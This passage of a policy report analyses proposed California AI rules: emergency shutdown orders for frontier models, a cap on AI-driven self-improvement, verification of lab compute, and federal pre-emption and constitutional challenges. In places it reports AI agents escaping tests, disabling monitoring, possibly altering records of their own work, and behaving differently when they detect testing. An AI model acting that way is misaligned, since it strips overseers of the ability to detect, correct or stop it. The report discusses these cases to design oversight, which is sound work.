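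To use this procedure, an agency must adopt a regulation that defines the emergencies covered and the orders the agency can issue. Cal OES could draft one now, which makes it a good task for Newsom's planned order. If Cal OES waited for the bill, it might go months with the legal power to stop a model but no lawful procedure for doing so.

The director of Cal OES seems the best choice to issue the first order. A governor may face more political pressure, and even a fast court hearing could take a day or more. The law could make the order expire after 72 hours unless a judge extends it. The state would also need engineers on call who understand the model, because a judge would need more than the director's general alarm to decide whether to extend the order.

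Britain is considering the same question. On 18 November, the day Newsom released his report, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed a "power to stop" among the gaps in the country's AI rules.

### What an order can stop

A shutdown order works best on a model that runs only on computers the developer controls. The company can close its app, cut off business customers, end a training run and stop its own staff from using the model. It can do this even at data centers outside California, so their location matters less than whether the company obeys. Internal use is harder for outsiders to check, because no customer would notice if the model kept running.

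Some developers also offer their models through other companies' cloud services, and they would need contracts and technical controls that let them stop these copies. SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut off a customer's resources. The new bills could include a similar duty.

No order can recall weights that a company has published. Anyone who downloaded them can keep running the model, change it or give it to someone else. Anyone who steals weights can do the same, and a developer in another country may ignore an order from California. State officials would have to deal with these risks before a release or theft, which is one reason to test models and protect their weights during training.

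An agent that has escaped a test is usually easier to stop than a model whose weights have been stolen. Even if the agent is active on another company's systems, the developer can stop it by turning off the model behind it, as long as that model still runs on the developer's servers. The shutdown won't undo what the agent has already done or remove any ordinary software the agent has left behind. If the agent has copied the model's weights elsewhere, a shutdown may not stop it.

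A kill switch also depends on the company knowing when to use it. OpenAI says it didn't know it had lost control during the Hugging Face attack, so it had no reason to shut the model down, and the state had no refusal to respond to. Better monitoring would have helped more than a new power to issue orders. The shutdown mechanism must also be separate from anything the model can change. OpenAI found that agents could disable monitoring, and a switch that works through the same systems might fail too.

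### The cost of a mistaken shutdown

A hospital might use a hosted model to summarize records and sort messages from patients. If the model suddenly stopped, staff would have to return to slower methods, and some patients would wait longer. A software company could lose a day's work, and a small business that built its product on the model might have nothing to sell.

The state needs to weigh these costs against a danger it can't measure precisely. Suppose a three-day shutdown would cost the developer and its customers $100 million, and officials fear a cyberattack that would cause $1 billion in damage. The shutdown is worth its cost if it reduces the chance of the attack by more than 10 percentage points. If the attack would cause $10 billion in damage, a reduction of more than one percentage point is enough. A law that required officials to show that a disaster was more likely than not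 would therefore block many sensible shutdowns. The law should accept a lower probability when the harm would be more severe, but still require written evidence.

Officials could often take a narrower step than shutting down the whole model. They could order a company to cut its AI agents' access to the internet, stop one dangerous use or return customers to an older version. Hospitals could keep using a restricted service while engineers investigate. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure. The new bills could also require them to prepare a fallback.

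These options will work only if companies have practiced them. A developer could run a yearly drill in which it moves customers to an older model, turns off the new one and times the process. Hospitals and other essential users could take part to find out, before an emergency, which of their systems would stop working.

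## Limiting the use of AI to build more powerful AI

In addition to shutdown orders for existing models, GovOps recommended giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which companies use AI to build more powerful AI. Senator Becker's bill would put a limit of this kind into law. Such a limit is probably the hardest of the new ideas to administer, because the state would be regulating research that happens inside a few companies and that outsiders rarely see.

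### How AI can improve AI

To develop a better AI model, researchers think of possible improvements, write code to test them, run experiments on large numbers of chips and study the results. They then decide which improvements to use in the next big training run. Having an AI model write the code speeds this up, but people still choose what to try and judge whether it worked.

Recursive self-improvement begins when AI does nearly all of this work, including the choosing and judging, and the model it produces takes over the research. If the new model is better at research, it can build its successor faster. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* explains that the effect could be large because only thousands of people work on developing the most advanced AI. A company can run many copies of a model at once, which could add the equivalent of millions of researchers.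 In an "intelligence explosion", years of progress would take months or less.

The work that AI can't yet do limits how much it can speed up research. If AI did a quarter of a research project instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, the lab would work only a third faster. If AI did 90 percent instantly, the lab would work ten times as fast, and at 99 percent, a hundred times as fast. A lab could therefore automate most of its research with fairly modest gains in speed, then speed up suddenly as AI took over the last human tasks.

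A shortage of chips could still slow AI research done by AI. Even a million AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas, so once research labor is almost free, computing power becomes the scarce resource. That is a good reason for the state to limit computing power rather than, say, the number of AI agents a lab can use.

### How close the labs are

AI writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* by Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI was completing 26 percent of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. In September, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks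 that would take its staff days. Perrigo (2026) pointed out in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* that both companies are working to build self-improving AI while warning about its dangers.

Anthropic's figure measures the share of the work done by AI, not how much faster the company's research has become, and people still supervise. AI probably took over the easiest tasks first, so the trend may slow well before it reaches 100 percent. Still, if the share can rise by 25 percentage points in five months, the labs may work quite differently by the time a regulator has spent a year writing a definition.

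Forecasts of full automation vary widely. On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo estimated about a 50 percent chance that AI will do the whole research process by the end of 2028. He and his team thought it could happen "any year now". If they are right, a law that takes effect in January 2028 could come too late.

Other experts have expected a much longer wait. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and the combined answers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. That is harder than automating AI research alone. Many of the researchers would probably give an earlier date now, three years later.

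*When AI Builds AI* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about how far the automation of AI research could go. It also examines what new evidence could help settle the question. Regular figures from the labs would be some of the most useful evidence, which is a reason to make companies disclose them even if the state never sets a cap.

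### A cap or the power to set one

Along with the cap, GovOps recommended requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The Governor's office mentioned "authority to cap" self-improvement in its November release but gave no figure. GovOps is therefore proposing that the state have the power to set a cap, and companies would face no limit until the state used that power.

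Charlie Bullock of LawAI described the same recommendation as "BANNING RECURSIVE SELF-IMPROVEMENT" in a post that the Governor of California's office listed among favorable reactions. A state that can choose the cap could presumably set it at zero, which would be a ban for as long as it lasted. But lawmakers who vote to grant that power wouldn't be voting for a ban, and they should say in the statute whether the agency may set the cap at zero.

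AVERI, the nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, wants independent verification organizations to make it their first priority to monitor steps toward AI self-improvement. This order makes sense because an agency can't choose a reasonable cap without knowing how much computing power the labs already use. A cap based on a bad guess could either stop ordinary research or have no effect.

AVERI also supports treating a company that invests heavily in AI research as a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. Otherwise, a well-funded startup could pursue self-improving AI for years without earning revenue, and so avoid SB 53's heavier duties.

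### Becker's bill and the moratorium

Senator Josh Becker calls his proposal "pacing" legislation, a word that people in AI use in two ways. Kokotajlo says that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have all agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", which means slowing the development of the most advanced models. Becker's announcement uses the word in a sense that sounds much milder, ensuring that AI safety "keeps pace with innovation". His bill would do some of each, slowing development and helping safety keep up.

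The bill has four main parts, according to Focal News:

- Leading developers would publish monthly reports on their most advanced models, including how much computing power went to safety and how much to advancing capabilities. Independent evaluators would verify the reports.
- A cap would limit the share of a company's computing power that it could devote to recursive self-improvement.
- A company would have to wait before using a new model internally to train other models.
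- Cal OES would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter and could adjust both.

The waiting period would fill a gap in current law. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a lab releases a model, so a lab can use an unreleased model to help build its successor without publishing a report. A wait would give evaluators time to test the model before the lab used it to develop the next one.

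On the day Becker introduced the bill, KTVU reported that the legislative package included a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. The moratorium is probably part of Becker's bill and not a separate one. The bill's waiting period temporarily bans one use of a new model, so lawmakers could easily have called it a moratorium. The package would also strengthen human oversight, which fits the bill's title, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. If a second bill temporarily halted all self-improvement, Becker's cap would have nothing to limit until the halt ended.

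Early coverage describes how the limits would work but not how strict they would be. The bill would mostly create paperwork if the cap were high and the wait lasted a few days, but it would nearly stop the use of AI to build more powerful AI if the cap were near zero and the wait lasted a year. Leonie Kessler of the Secure AI Project, one of the sponsors, described the bill as one of the strongest AI safety measures in the country, but its strength will depend on the size of the cap and the length of the wait.

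Whether companies obey the cap will also depend on the penalty. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would be a small cost for a lab that thought breaking the cap would put it months ahead of its competitors. A penalty for each day of violation, or each unit of computing power above the cap, would work better. The bill could also let a court order the company to stop using a model trained in violation of the cap.

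### Defining self-improvement and choosing a measure

Published descriptions of recursive self-improvement differ on how much human involvement it allows. The California governor's office describes an AI model that designs its own successor "without human input". Focal News describes AI systems that build more capable successors, but does not exclude human input. The table shows how much this difference could matter.

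| What happens in the lab | Covered if the law says "without human input"? | Covered if AI only has to build a more capable successor? |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer designs an experiment and AI writes the code | No | Probably not |
| AI designs and runs hundreds of experiments, and an engineer picks the best results | No | Probably |
| AI designs and trains a new model, and an engineer approves the final training run | Probably not | Yes |
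| AI does all the work and puts the new model in charge of the next round | Yes | Yes |

The narrow definition is too easy to avoid, because a lab could keep one person in the process to click "approve". The broad one might cover a lot of what labs already do. Lawmakers could put examples like these in the statute and set different limits for each, such as disclosure when AI runs the experiments and a cap when it also chooses the research direction.

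The state then needs something to measure. Human approval fits the bill's purpose of keeping people in control, but it is easy to fake. If AI proposes 400 experiments a day, an engineer who spends eight hours approving them has 72 seconds for each. An approval also means little if the person giving it relies on the AI's own explanation of the work. In his testimony, Kokotajlo quoted OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

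The share of research that AI does, which Anthropic reported as 26 percent, is closer to the real concern, but it has no natural unit. If AI runs 900 small experiments and people run 100 very large ones, AI does 90 percent of the research by number of experiments but might do only 10 percent by computing power. A company could choose whichever measure kept it below a limit.

Computing power is the easiest to count, so Becker's choice is reasonable. The main weakness is that a company can use the same chips to serve customers, test safety or train a successor, and the company decides how to label the work. Kokotajlo suggested a simpler cap on all AI research and development. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend around half of their computing power on it, and proposed reducing this to, for example, 10 percent. Nobody would have to decide whether a person or an AI was in charge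 of an experiment, but the cap would also restrict ordinary research that poses much less danger.

### How a lab could obey the cap and still speed up

A hypothetical lab has one million AI chips in January 2027. The state caps self-improvement at 10 percent of the lab's computing power, so the lab can use 100,000 chips for it. Over the year, the lab doubles its chip count, and better methods triple the research each chip can do. The table assumes steady growth and measures research by the number of chips it would have required in January 2027.

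| Date | Chips | Research per chip | Research allowed by a fixed 10 percent cap | Cap needed to keep research constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 1.00 million | 1.0 | 100,000 | 10 percent |
| April 2027 | 1.19 million | 1.3 | 157,000 | 6.4 percent |
| July 2027 | 1.41 million | 1.7 | 245,000 | 4.1 percent |
| October 2027 | 1.68 million | 2.3 | 383,000 | 2.6 percent |
| January 2028 | 2.00 million | 3.0 | 600,000 | 1.7 percent |

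The lab obeys the cap all year and still ends up doing six times as much of this research as it did at the start. To return the research to its starting level each quarter, Cal OES would have to cut the cap by more than a third every time, and the research would still grow by 57 percent between reviews. Limiting the number of chips instead of their share would stop the lab from doing more research by buying more chips, but it wouldn't address the gains from better methods. Those gains can be large, as Kaplan's account of the 2026 Claude models suggests.

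A fixed cap would still slow the lab down. If the lab would otherwise have used half its chips for self-improvement, the cap reduces that work to a fifth of what it would have been. At these growth rates, that puts the lab about 11 months behind. The real delay might be longer, because some of the better methods would have come from research the cap prevented.

The waiting period would matter more as AI research speeds up, whereas a fixed cap would allow more and more research. Suppose a lab takes four months to build each new model and must then wait two months before using it to train another. It can go through two generations a year instead of three. If AI later cuts the building time to one month, the lab can go through four generations a year instead of 12. With a two-month wait, it could never exceed six, however fast its AI worked.

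Labs would also look for ways around the wait. A company could keep updating an old model and argue that it had never made a new one, or make fewer models, each with a bigger improvement. The bill needs to define how large an update can be before the wait applies. A test based on computing power alone would miss an update that made the model much better at research with very little extra training.

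### Checking the figures inside a company

Large computing clusters normally keep records of each job, including who started it, how many chips it used and for how long. An evaluator could add up the chip time and compare the total with the number of chips the company owns or rents and the electricity its data centers use. A large difference might reveal hidden work. The evaluator could then check whether the company had labeled a random sample of jobs correctly.

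The labels are the hard part, because a record of chip use doesn't show why someone ran an experiment. An AI that does a lab's research might also be able to alter the records of how much it did, since OpenAI's internal agents were able to disable monitoring. Companies should keep a copy of the records where their AI systems can't change it.

Kokotajlo complained that OpenAI had allowed METR to investigate only one of several incidents and had given it just six days on site. Spending even six working days a month at each of five labs would take 30 working days, more than one team has in a month. The state would need at least two full-time teams for this bill alone, and they would have to understand the research well enough to recognize a misleading label.

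Better tools could make verification less work. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends that the federal government speed up development of technology for verifying AI. California could start with the records that already exist and add stronger methods as they become available. In the meantime, it could set the cap a little lower than it wants, to allow for measurement errors.

### When to lift a limit

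A temporary moratorium needs a clear way to end. It could expire while the danger is growing if the law sets only a date, or become permanent if the law sets only a condition, such as proof that self-improvement is safe, because nobody can provide that proof. Congress may face the same problem. Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. A delay in writing those safeguards would extend the ban.

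California could combine the two. The moratorium could expire after a year unless Cal OES published evidence for renewing it, and the agency could lift it earlier if a company met specific conditions. For example, evaluators might secretly add a flaw to a model's design and check whether the company's staff could find it without relying on an AI's explanations. The company might also have to show that it could stop a training run and return to an earlier model.

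The state shouldn't rely only on a model's good behavior in safety tests. Kokotajlo warned that AI models increasingly know when someone is testing them, so their behavior in tests may soon provide almost no evidence of what they will do in new situations. He also said it was getting harder to monitor models by reading their written reasoning. If he is right, the state should give more weight to whether people can detect and correct a model's mistakes than to whether it appears to make any.

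Cal OES could also raise the cap gradually, for example from 10 to 15 percent, and observe the effects for a quarter before raising it again. This would limit the damage from a wrong decision in either direction. But the companies would argue for a higher cap at every review, and they would have much more money and expertise than the agency. The statute should require Cal OES to publish its reasons, so that lawmakers can judge whether it changed the cap because of new evidence or because of pressure from the companies.

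### Objections and replies

Critics can reasonably say that no one has precisely defined recursive self-improvement, and that a company shouldn't be penalized for guessing wrong. Supporters can answer that only five labs would have to comply, and that they could ask the state about difficult cases before starting work. A lab that already tells the public what share of its research is done by AI should also be able to apply a definition written by someone else. This reply is more convincing for disclosure than for a cap, because a small mistake in a report does much less harm than a mistaken order to stop a project.

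Companies might also move the work elsewhere. Moving the chips wouldn't help them much if the law limited what a company with offices in California could do anywhere, though such a law would be harder to defend in court. Moving the whole company would be slow, and many researchers might prefer to stay and work for a competitor. But California can't do much about a foreign lab that does no business in the state. If the five covered labs slowed down and a foreign lab didn't, the state could end up with less influence over the most dangerous research.

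The best reply to this objection is that a state rule would make it easier for California's labs to slow down together. Amodei, Altman and Musk say they want to pace frontier AI development, but a company that slows down alone gives its rivals an advantage. Kokotajlo wants the federal government to step in, and a national limit would cover more companies than California's could. Still, a state limit could show whether the measurements work before Congress or other governments try them.

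A strict cap could also slow safety researchers, who use AI to look for flaws in models. Becker's monthly reports would list safety and capabilities separately, so the cap could exempt safety work. But the two often overlap. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer for some users and a better research assistant. A complete exemption would give labs an incentive to call almost everything safety research.

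A narrower exemption could cover work whose results the lab doesn't use to train a more capable model, such as testing for deception or looking for security flaws. If the lab later wanted to use a result in training, it could count the computing power against that quarter's cap. Some useful projects would still have to wait, but the labs could give them more of the computing power the cap freed. Kokotajlo expects a limit on AI research to leave more computing power for safety work and useful products, and to lower prices for customers. Lawmakers shouldn't count on companies making that shift on their own, because a company might instead leave the chips idle or rent them to a lab the law doesn't cover.

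Finally, the intelligence explosion may never happen. Research could run into diminishing returns, or some tasks could remain very hard to automate. In that case, a cap would delay some of AI's benefits, including medical ones, to prevent a disaster that would not have happened anyway. But if AI is a poor substitute for human researchers, the labs would also lose less from a limit on that use. The cap would hold back the most progress if self-improvement worked very well, which is also when the state would have the strongest reason to want one.

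## Defending state rules against federal pre-emption and lawsuits

Even if the Legislature passes every bill Newsom wants, Congress could override the new laws or a judge could block them. The U.S. Constitution makes valid federal law superior to state law, so a federal statute can displace, or pre-empt, a California one. President Trump has spent a year trying to stop states from regulating AI, but Congress has not passed the statute he would need to pre-empt their laws.

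### How federal law displaces state law

Congress can pre-empt state law in three ways. It can do so explicitly, as in the Clean Air Act, which generally bars states from setting their own emission limits for new cars but makes an exception for California. It can regulate a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state rules. It can also pass a law that conflicts with a state one, either because nobody can obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Congress can instead set a minimum and let states go further, as it does with the minimum wage.

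The president can't override state law alone. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog explains that federal agencies interpret and enforce statutes but can't override state law without authority from a statute. The Supreme Court applied the same principle to a president in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). George W. Bush had issued a memorandum telling state courts to follow an international court's ruling on foreign prisoners, and the justices held that the memorandum did not displace Texas law.

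### What the Trump administration has done

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of federal broadband money that doesn't pay for building networks. California could therefore lose funding over a law that remains in force.

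The Justice Department has since backed Elon Musk's company xAI in lawsuits against two states. xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 over a law meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems, and the department joined the case later that month. Colorado's law was the only one that Trump's order had singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring and authorizing discrimination based on race and sex, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. That argument would not work against California's safety bills, which have nothing to do with race or sex.

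Colorado agreed temporarily not to enforce its law against xAI, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement. Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024, so the lawsuit was probably not the only reason. Still, California's opponents may not need to win in court if they can persuade a new governor to compromise.

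xAI fared worse in the other case, its challenge to Minnesota's ban on tools that make fake nude images. The Justice Department supported the challenge in August (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*), but a federal judge refused to block the ban in September, and xAI appealed.

The Federal Trade Commission tried another approach in July, when it proposed a policy statement suggesting that existing federal law already pre-empts state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) pointed out that Colorado had already repealed the law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to pre-empt state law. Even if the commission's theory worked, it would be hard to apply to audits or incident reports, because it concerns the accuracy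 of what AI systems tell people.

### Congress after the midterms

Legislation is a more serious threat to California. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and later proposals have been narrower. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft in June 2026 that would have pre-empted state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

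Their current bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. It would not affect general laws, so Bonta could presumably continue his suit against OpenAI.

After the election, Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but let those that protect people more stay in force. The table shows how each version might affect the California proposals.

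| Proposed California rule | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Trahan's floor |
|---|---|---|
| State safety standards | Probably survive, unless a court treats them as transparency or auditing rules | Survive if stricter than any federal standards |
| Mandatory outside audits | Blocked | Survive if stricter |
| Incident reports within 48 hours | Blocked | Survive if the federal deadline is longer |
| Emergency shutdown orders | Probably survive | Probably survive |
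| Cap on self-improvement | Probably survives, but the monthly reports might not | Unclear, because there may be no similar federal rule to compare it with |

The effect on California depends largely on what "new" means. If it means obligations that states adopt after the federal law passes, SB 53 is safe, and California has a good reason to finish its own bills first. If it means anything beyond what federal law requires, passing bills early won't help. The floor can also be hard to apply, because someone has to decide which law is more protective. A 48-hour deadline is obviously stricter than a 72-hour one, but a judge would struggle to compare a state cap on computing power with a federal testing program.

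Several other federal bills would add safety rules:

- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems.
- Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want companies to build in a kill switch that a person can activate. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, announced a similar bill in September.
- Four senators, two from each party, want the FTC to enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, as reported by Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*.
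- Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligent AI altogether.

None of these looked likely to pass before the election. In *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that members of both parties expected no movement. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Senator Mark Warner of Virginia. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) reported that Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation and that Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax".

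Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) says this could bring a federal standard but probably won't end the patchwork of state laws. All the pending bills expire with the current Congress on 3 January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto bills until January 2029.

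Trump is therefore unlikely to get a broad ban on state AI laws from a Democratic Congress, and Democrats are unlikely to get strict safety rules past Trump. A compromise like the FRONTIER Act is possible, but California probably has at least several months before one could pass.

### Standards that bind companies nationwide

Until Congress acts, opponents have to rely mainly on the Constitution. The Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts also read it as limiting the states even when Congress has not legislated, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. The doctrine's main purpose is to stop states from favoring their own businesses over those from other states. California's bills would not do this, since many of the companies they restrict are in San Francisco.

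The leading recent case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), also came from California. Voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. Nearly all the pork sold in the state comes from elsewhere, and producers complained that Californians were dictating how farmers in Iowa kept their animals. The Supreme Court let the law stand, 5 to 4. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid because it has large effects in other states.

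Companies can still challenge state laws under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). That test allows a court to strike down a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses equally if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Six justices in the pork case kept the test, though they disagreed about how to apply it.

AI companies can argue that their burden is heavier than the farmers'. A farmer can raise some pigs for California and others for Texas, but a lab can't cheaply train a second frontier model for one state. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that some state proposals impose costs on the rest of the country that substantially outweigh their in-state benefits. But a judge would have to weigh those costs against the chance of preventing a disaster, and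 judges are generally reluctant to do that, which helps California. The International Center for Law & Economics' *State Laws with Out-of-State Economic Impacts* (2025) criticizes this reluctance and calls for Congress to step in, which suggests that even opponents of state regulation don't expect much help from the courts.

State safety standards will probably survive this challenge, especially if they apply to models that companies offer in California. Becker's cap on self-improvement is more vulnerable because it would limit research that a company might carry out entirely in a Texas data center, on a model that no Californian can use. In *Daniels Sharpsmart v. Smith* (2018), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, stopped state officials from punishing a company for how it disposed of medical waste in other states. The pork decision may have weakened that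 precedent, but a company could still use it against the cap. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by covering work that a company directs from California, wherever its chips are.

### Forcing companies to disclose information

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people speak, and this includes making companies publish reports. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests a judge might use:

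- Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass.
- Under the *Central Hudson* test for commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- Under the *Zauderer* test, the state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures if they reasonably relate to a substantial interest and aren't too burdensome. Most laws pass.

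Much of the dispute is over which test applies, and the *Zauderer* test has become harder to rely on. In 2018, the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a California law requiring pregnancy centers that oppose abortion to post notices. Becerra, then California's attorney general, was the named defendant. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit used strict scrutiny to block another California law, which required social media companies to report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. It also blocked a requirement that online services assess the risks their products posed to children, because companies had to give opinions about harmful content.

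xAI is now testing how these rulings apply to AI. It sued over AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. The company says this forces it to speak and to give away trade secrets, and that the law is too vague. California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product, and that xAI hasn't identified any specific secret it would have to reveal.

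On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied the *Central Hudson* test, but said xAI still had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked where the state's power to demand information ends. The law remains in effect during the appeal.

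The new incident reports look fairly safe from legal challenge because a company would report facts about when a model escaped, what it did and whether anyone was hurt. Sending the reports only to the state should help but isn't a complete defense, because the Ninth Circuit blocked child safety assessments that also went to officials.

The public frameworks that SB 53 already requires are easier to attack, because a company has to explain which risks it considers catastrophic and how it weighs them. Becker's monthly reports fall in between. The number of chips a company used is a fact, but dividing them between "safety" and "capabilities" takes judgment. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise lawmakers to ask for facts instead of judgments and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. Becker could follow this advice by having companies report what each large project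 did and letting the state sort the projects into categories.

A company might also argue that a shutdown order silences its chatbot and the people who use it. But in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York officials close a bookstore where prostitution was taking place, because their reason for closing it had nothing to do with the books. An order to stop a model from attacking computer networks should therefore be easier to defend than one based on the model's responses to users.

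### A shutdown before a hearing

The Fourteenth Amendment bars a state from taking someone's property without due process of law, which usually means a hearing first. A hearing could take days, but the proposed shutdown power is for emergencies when the state can't wait.

Courts have long let officials act against a danger before holding a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let city inspectors seize and destroy spoiled poultry without a hearing because the owner could sue afterward. *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981) is a better parallel. It concerned a federal law that let inspectors immediately stop mining that posed an imminent danger. The Court upheld this power because the law described the danger clearly enough and gave mine owners a quick way to challenge an order.

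California could still lose if it copied only the first half of that system. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a horse trainer after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a full hearing, but found that it had violated his rights by not guaranteeing a prompt one afterward. A California bill would have a good chance of surviving a challenge if it clearly defined an emergency and guaranteed a hearing within a few days, but it would be very vulnerable if it didn't define an emergency or provide an appeal.

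Due process also requires laws to be clear enough that people can tell what they prohibit. Vagueness may be a bigger problem for the self-improvement cap than for shutdown orders, because the cap's definition is disputed. Letting labs ask for a ruling in advance would help the state defend the cap against a vagueness claim.

### Can companies sue over an order to prepare?

A lawsuit against Newsom's planned order would almost certainly fail if the order only told agencies to prepare. Federal courts decide a dispute only when someone has suffered a concrete injury or soon will. In *Texas v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court refused to rule on a claim because it depended on future events that might never happen. Newsom's order depends on bills that lawmakers could still change or reject, and a draft form from GovOps would cost OpenAI nothing. The Justice Department would face much the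 same obstacle if it sued.

California's courts take a similar view. In 1982, the state's Supreme Court declined to rule on the Coastal Commission's guidelines for public access to beaches because the challenge was not tied to a particular property. An order limited to research, hiring and drafting would be safer than one that immediately made the state's AI suppliers accept outside audits, because a supplier that lost a contract would have a concrete loss to sue over.

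Agencies can therefore do months of work before a judge looks at any of it, and they can use that time to collect evidence for the lawsuits that will follow. Under the *Central Hudson* test, the state may have to explain why it needs particular information and why less would not be enough. A study GovOps finished before the law passed would be more convincing than reasons the state's lawyers thought of afterward. Officials should write carefully, though. xAI tried to use a legislative analysis of AB 2013 to show that the law's real target was bias, and failed partly because the words came from a supporter's testimony. A similar remark in a governor's order might do more damage to the state's case.

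Once Becerra signs a bill, companies that want to block it in court will need to move quickly. xAI asked for an emergency order against Minnesota's law on 29 July 2026, three days before the law was due to take effect and nearly three months after the governor signed it. The judge denied the request because of the delay, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, and later refused a longer injunction for largely the same reason.

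The choice between an ordinary bill and an urgency bill therefore also affects lawsuits. An ordinary bill would give companies months to seek an injunction before it took effect. An urgency bill would let the state begin enforcing the law while companies prepared their case, though they might get a faster hearing because no judge could fault them for delay.

### One national rule or many state rules

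In a March 2026 framework, the White House said it wants Congress to adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard". Supporters' best argument is that companies offer the same AI model nationwide, so the strictest large state can end up making rules for people who never voted for its lawmakers. *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, argues that AI affects interstate commerce and speech much more than the products states have traditionally regulated. Differing state rules are also harder on startups, which can't afford lawyers in 50 states as OpenAI can.

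In his September order, Newsom justified California's laws by pointing to "inaction by Congress". He has a strong case, because Congress has debated AI for years without passing a safety law for frontier models, even after last summer's break-ins. EPIC called the White House framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". If Congress removed state rules without replacing them, the single national standard would require nothing of companies.

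Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and suggest that California's experience can help Congress write a better federal law. Lawmakers in these three large states started from much the same design, which is some evidence against the fear of 50 unrelated state systems.

But the copies aren't identical. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's, and Illinois lawmakers voted to require outside audits. A company can satisfy both reporting deadlines by meeting the shorter one, and one good audit might satisfy several states if they accepted each other's auditors. Shutdown orders would be harder to reconcile. If California ordered a company to turn off a model that hospitals in New York were using, New York would have no say, which may be the best argument for giving the power to order shutdowns to the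 federal government.
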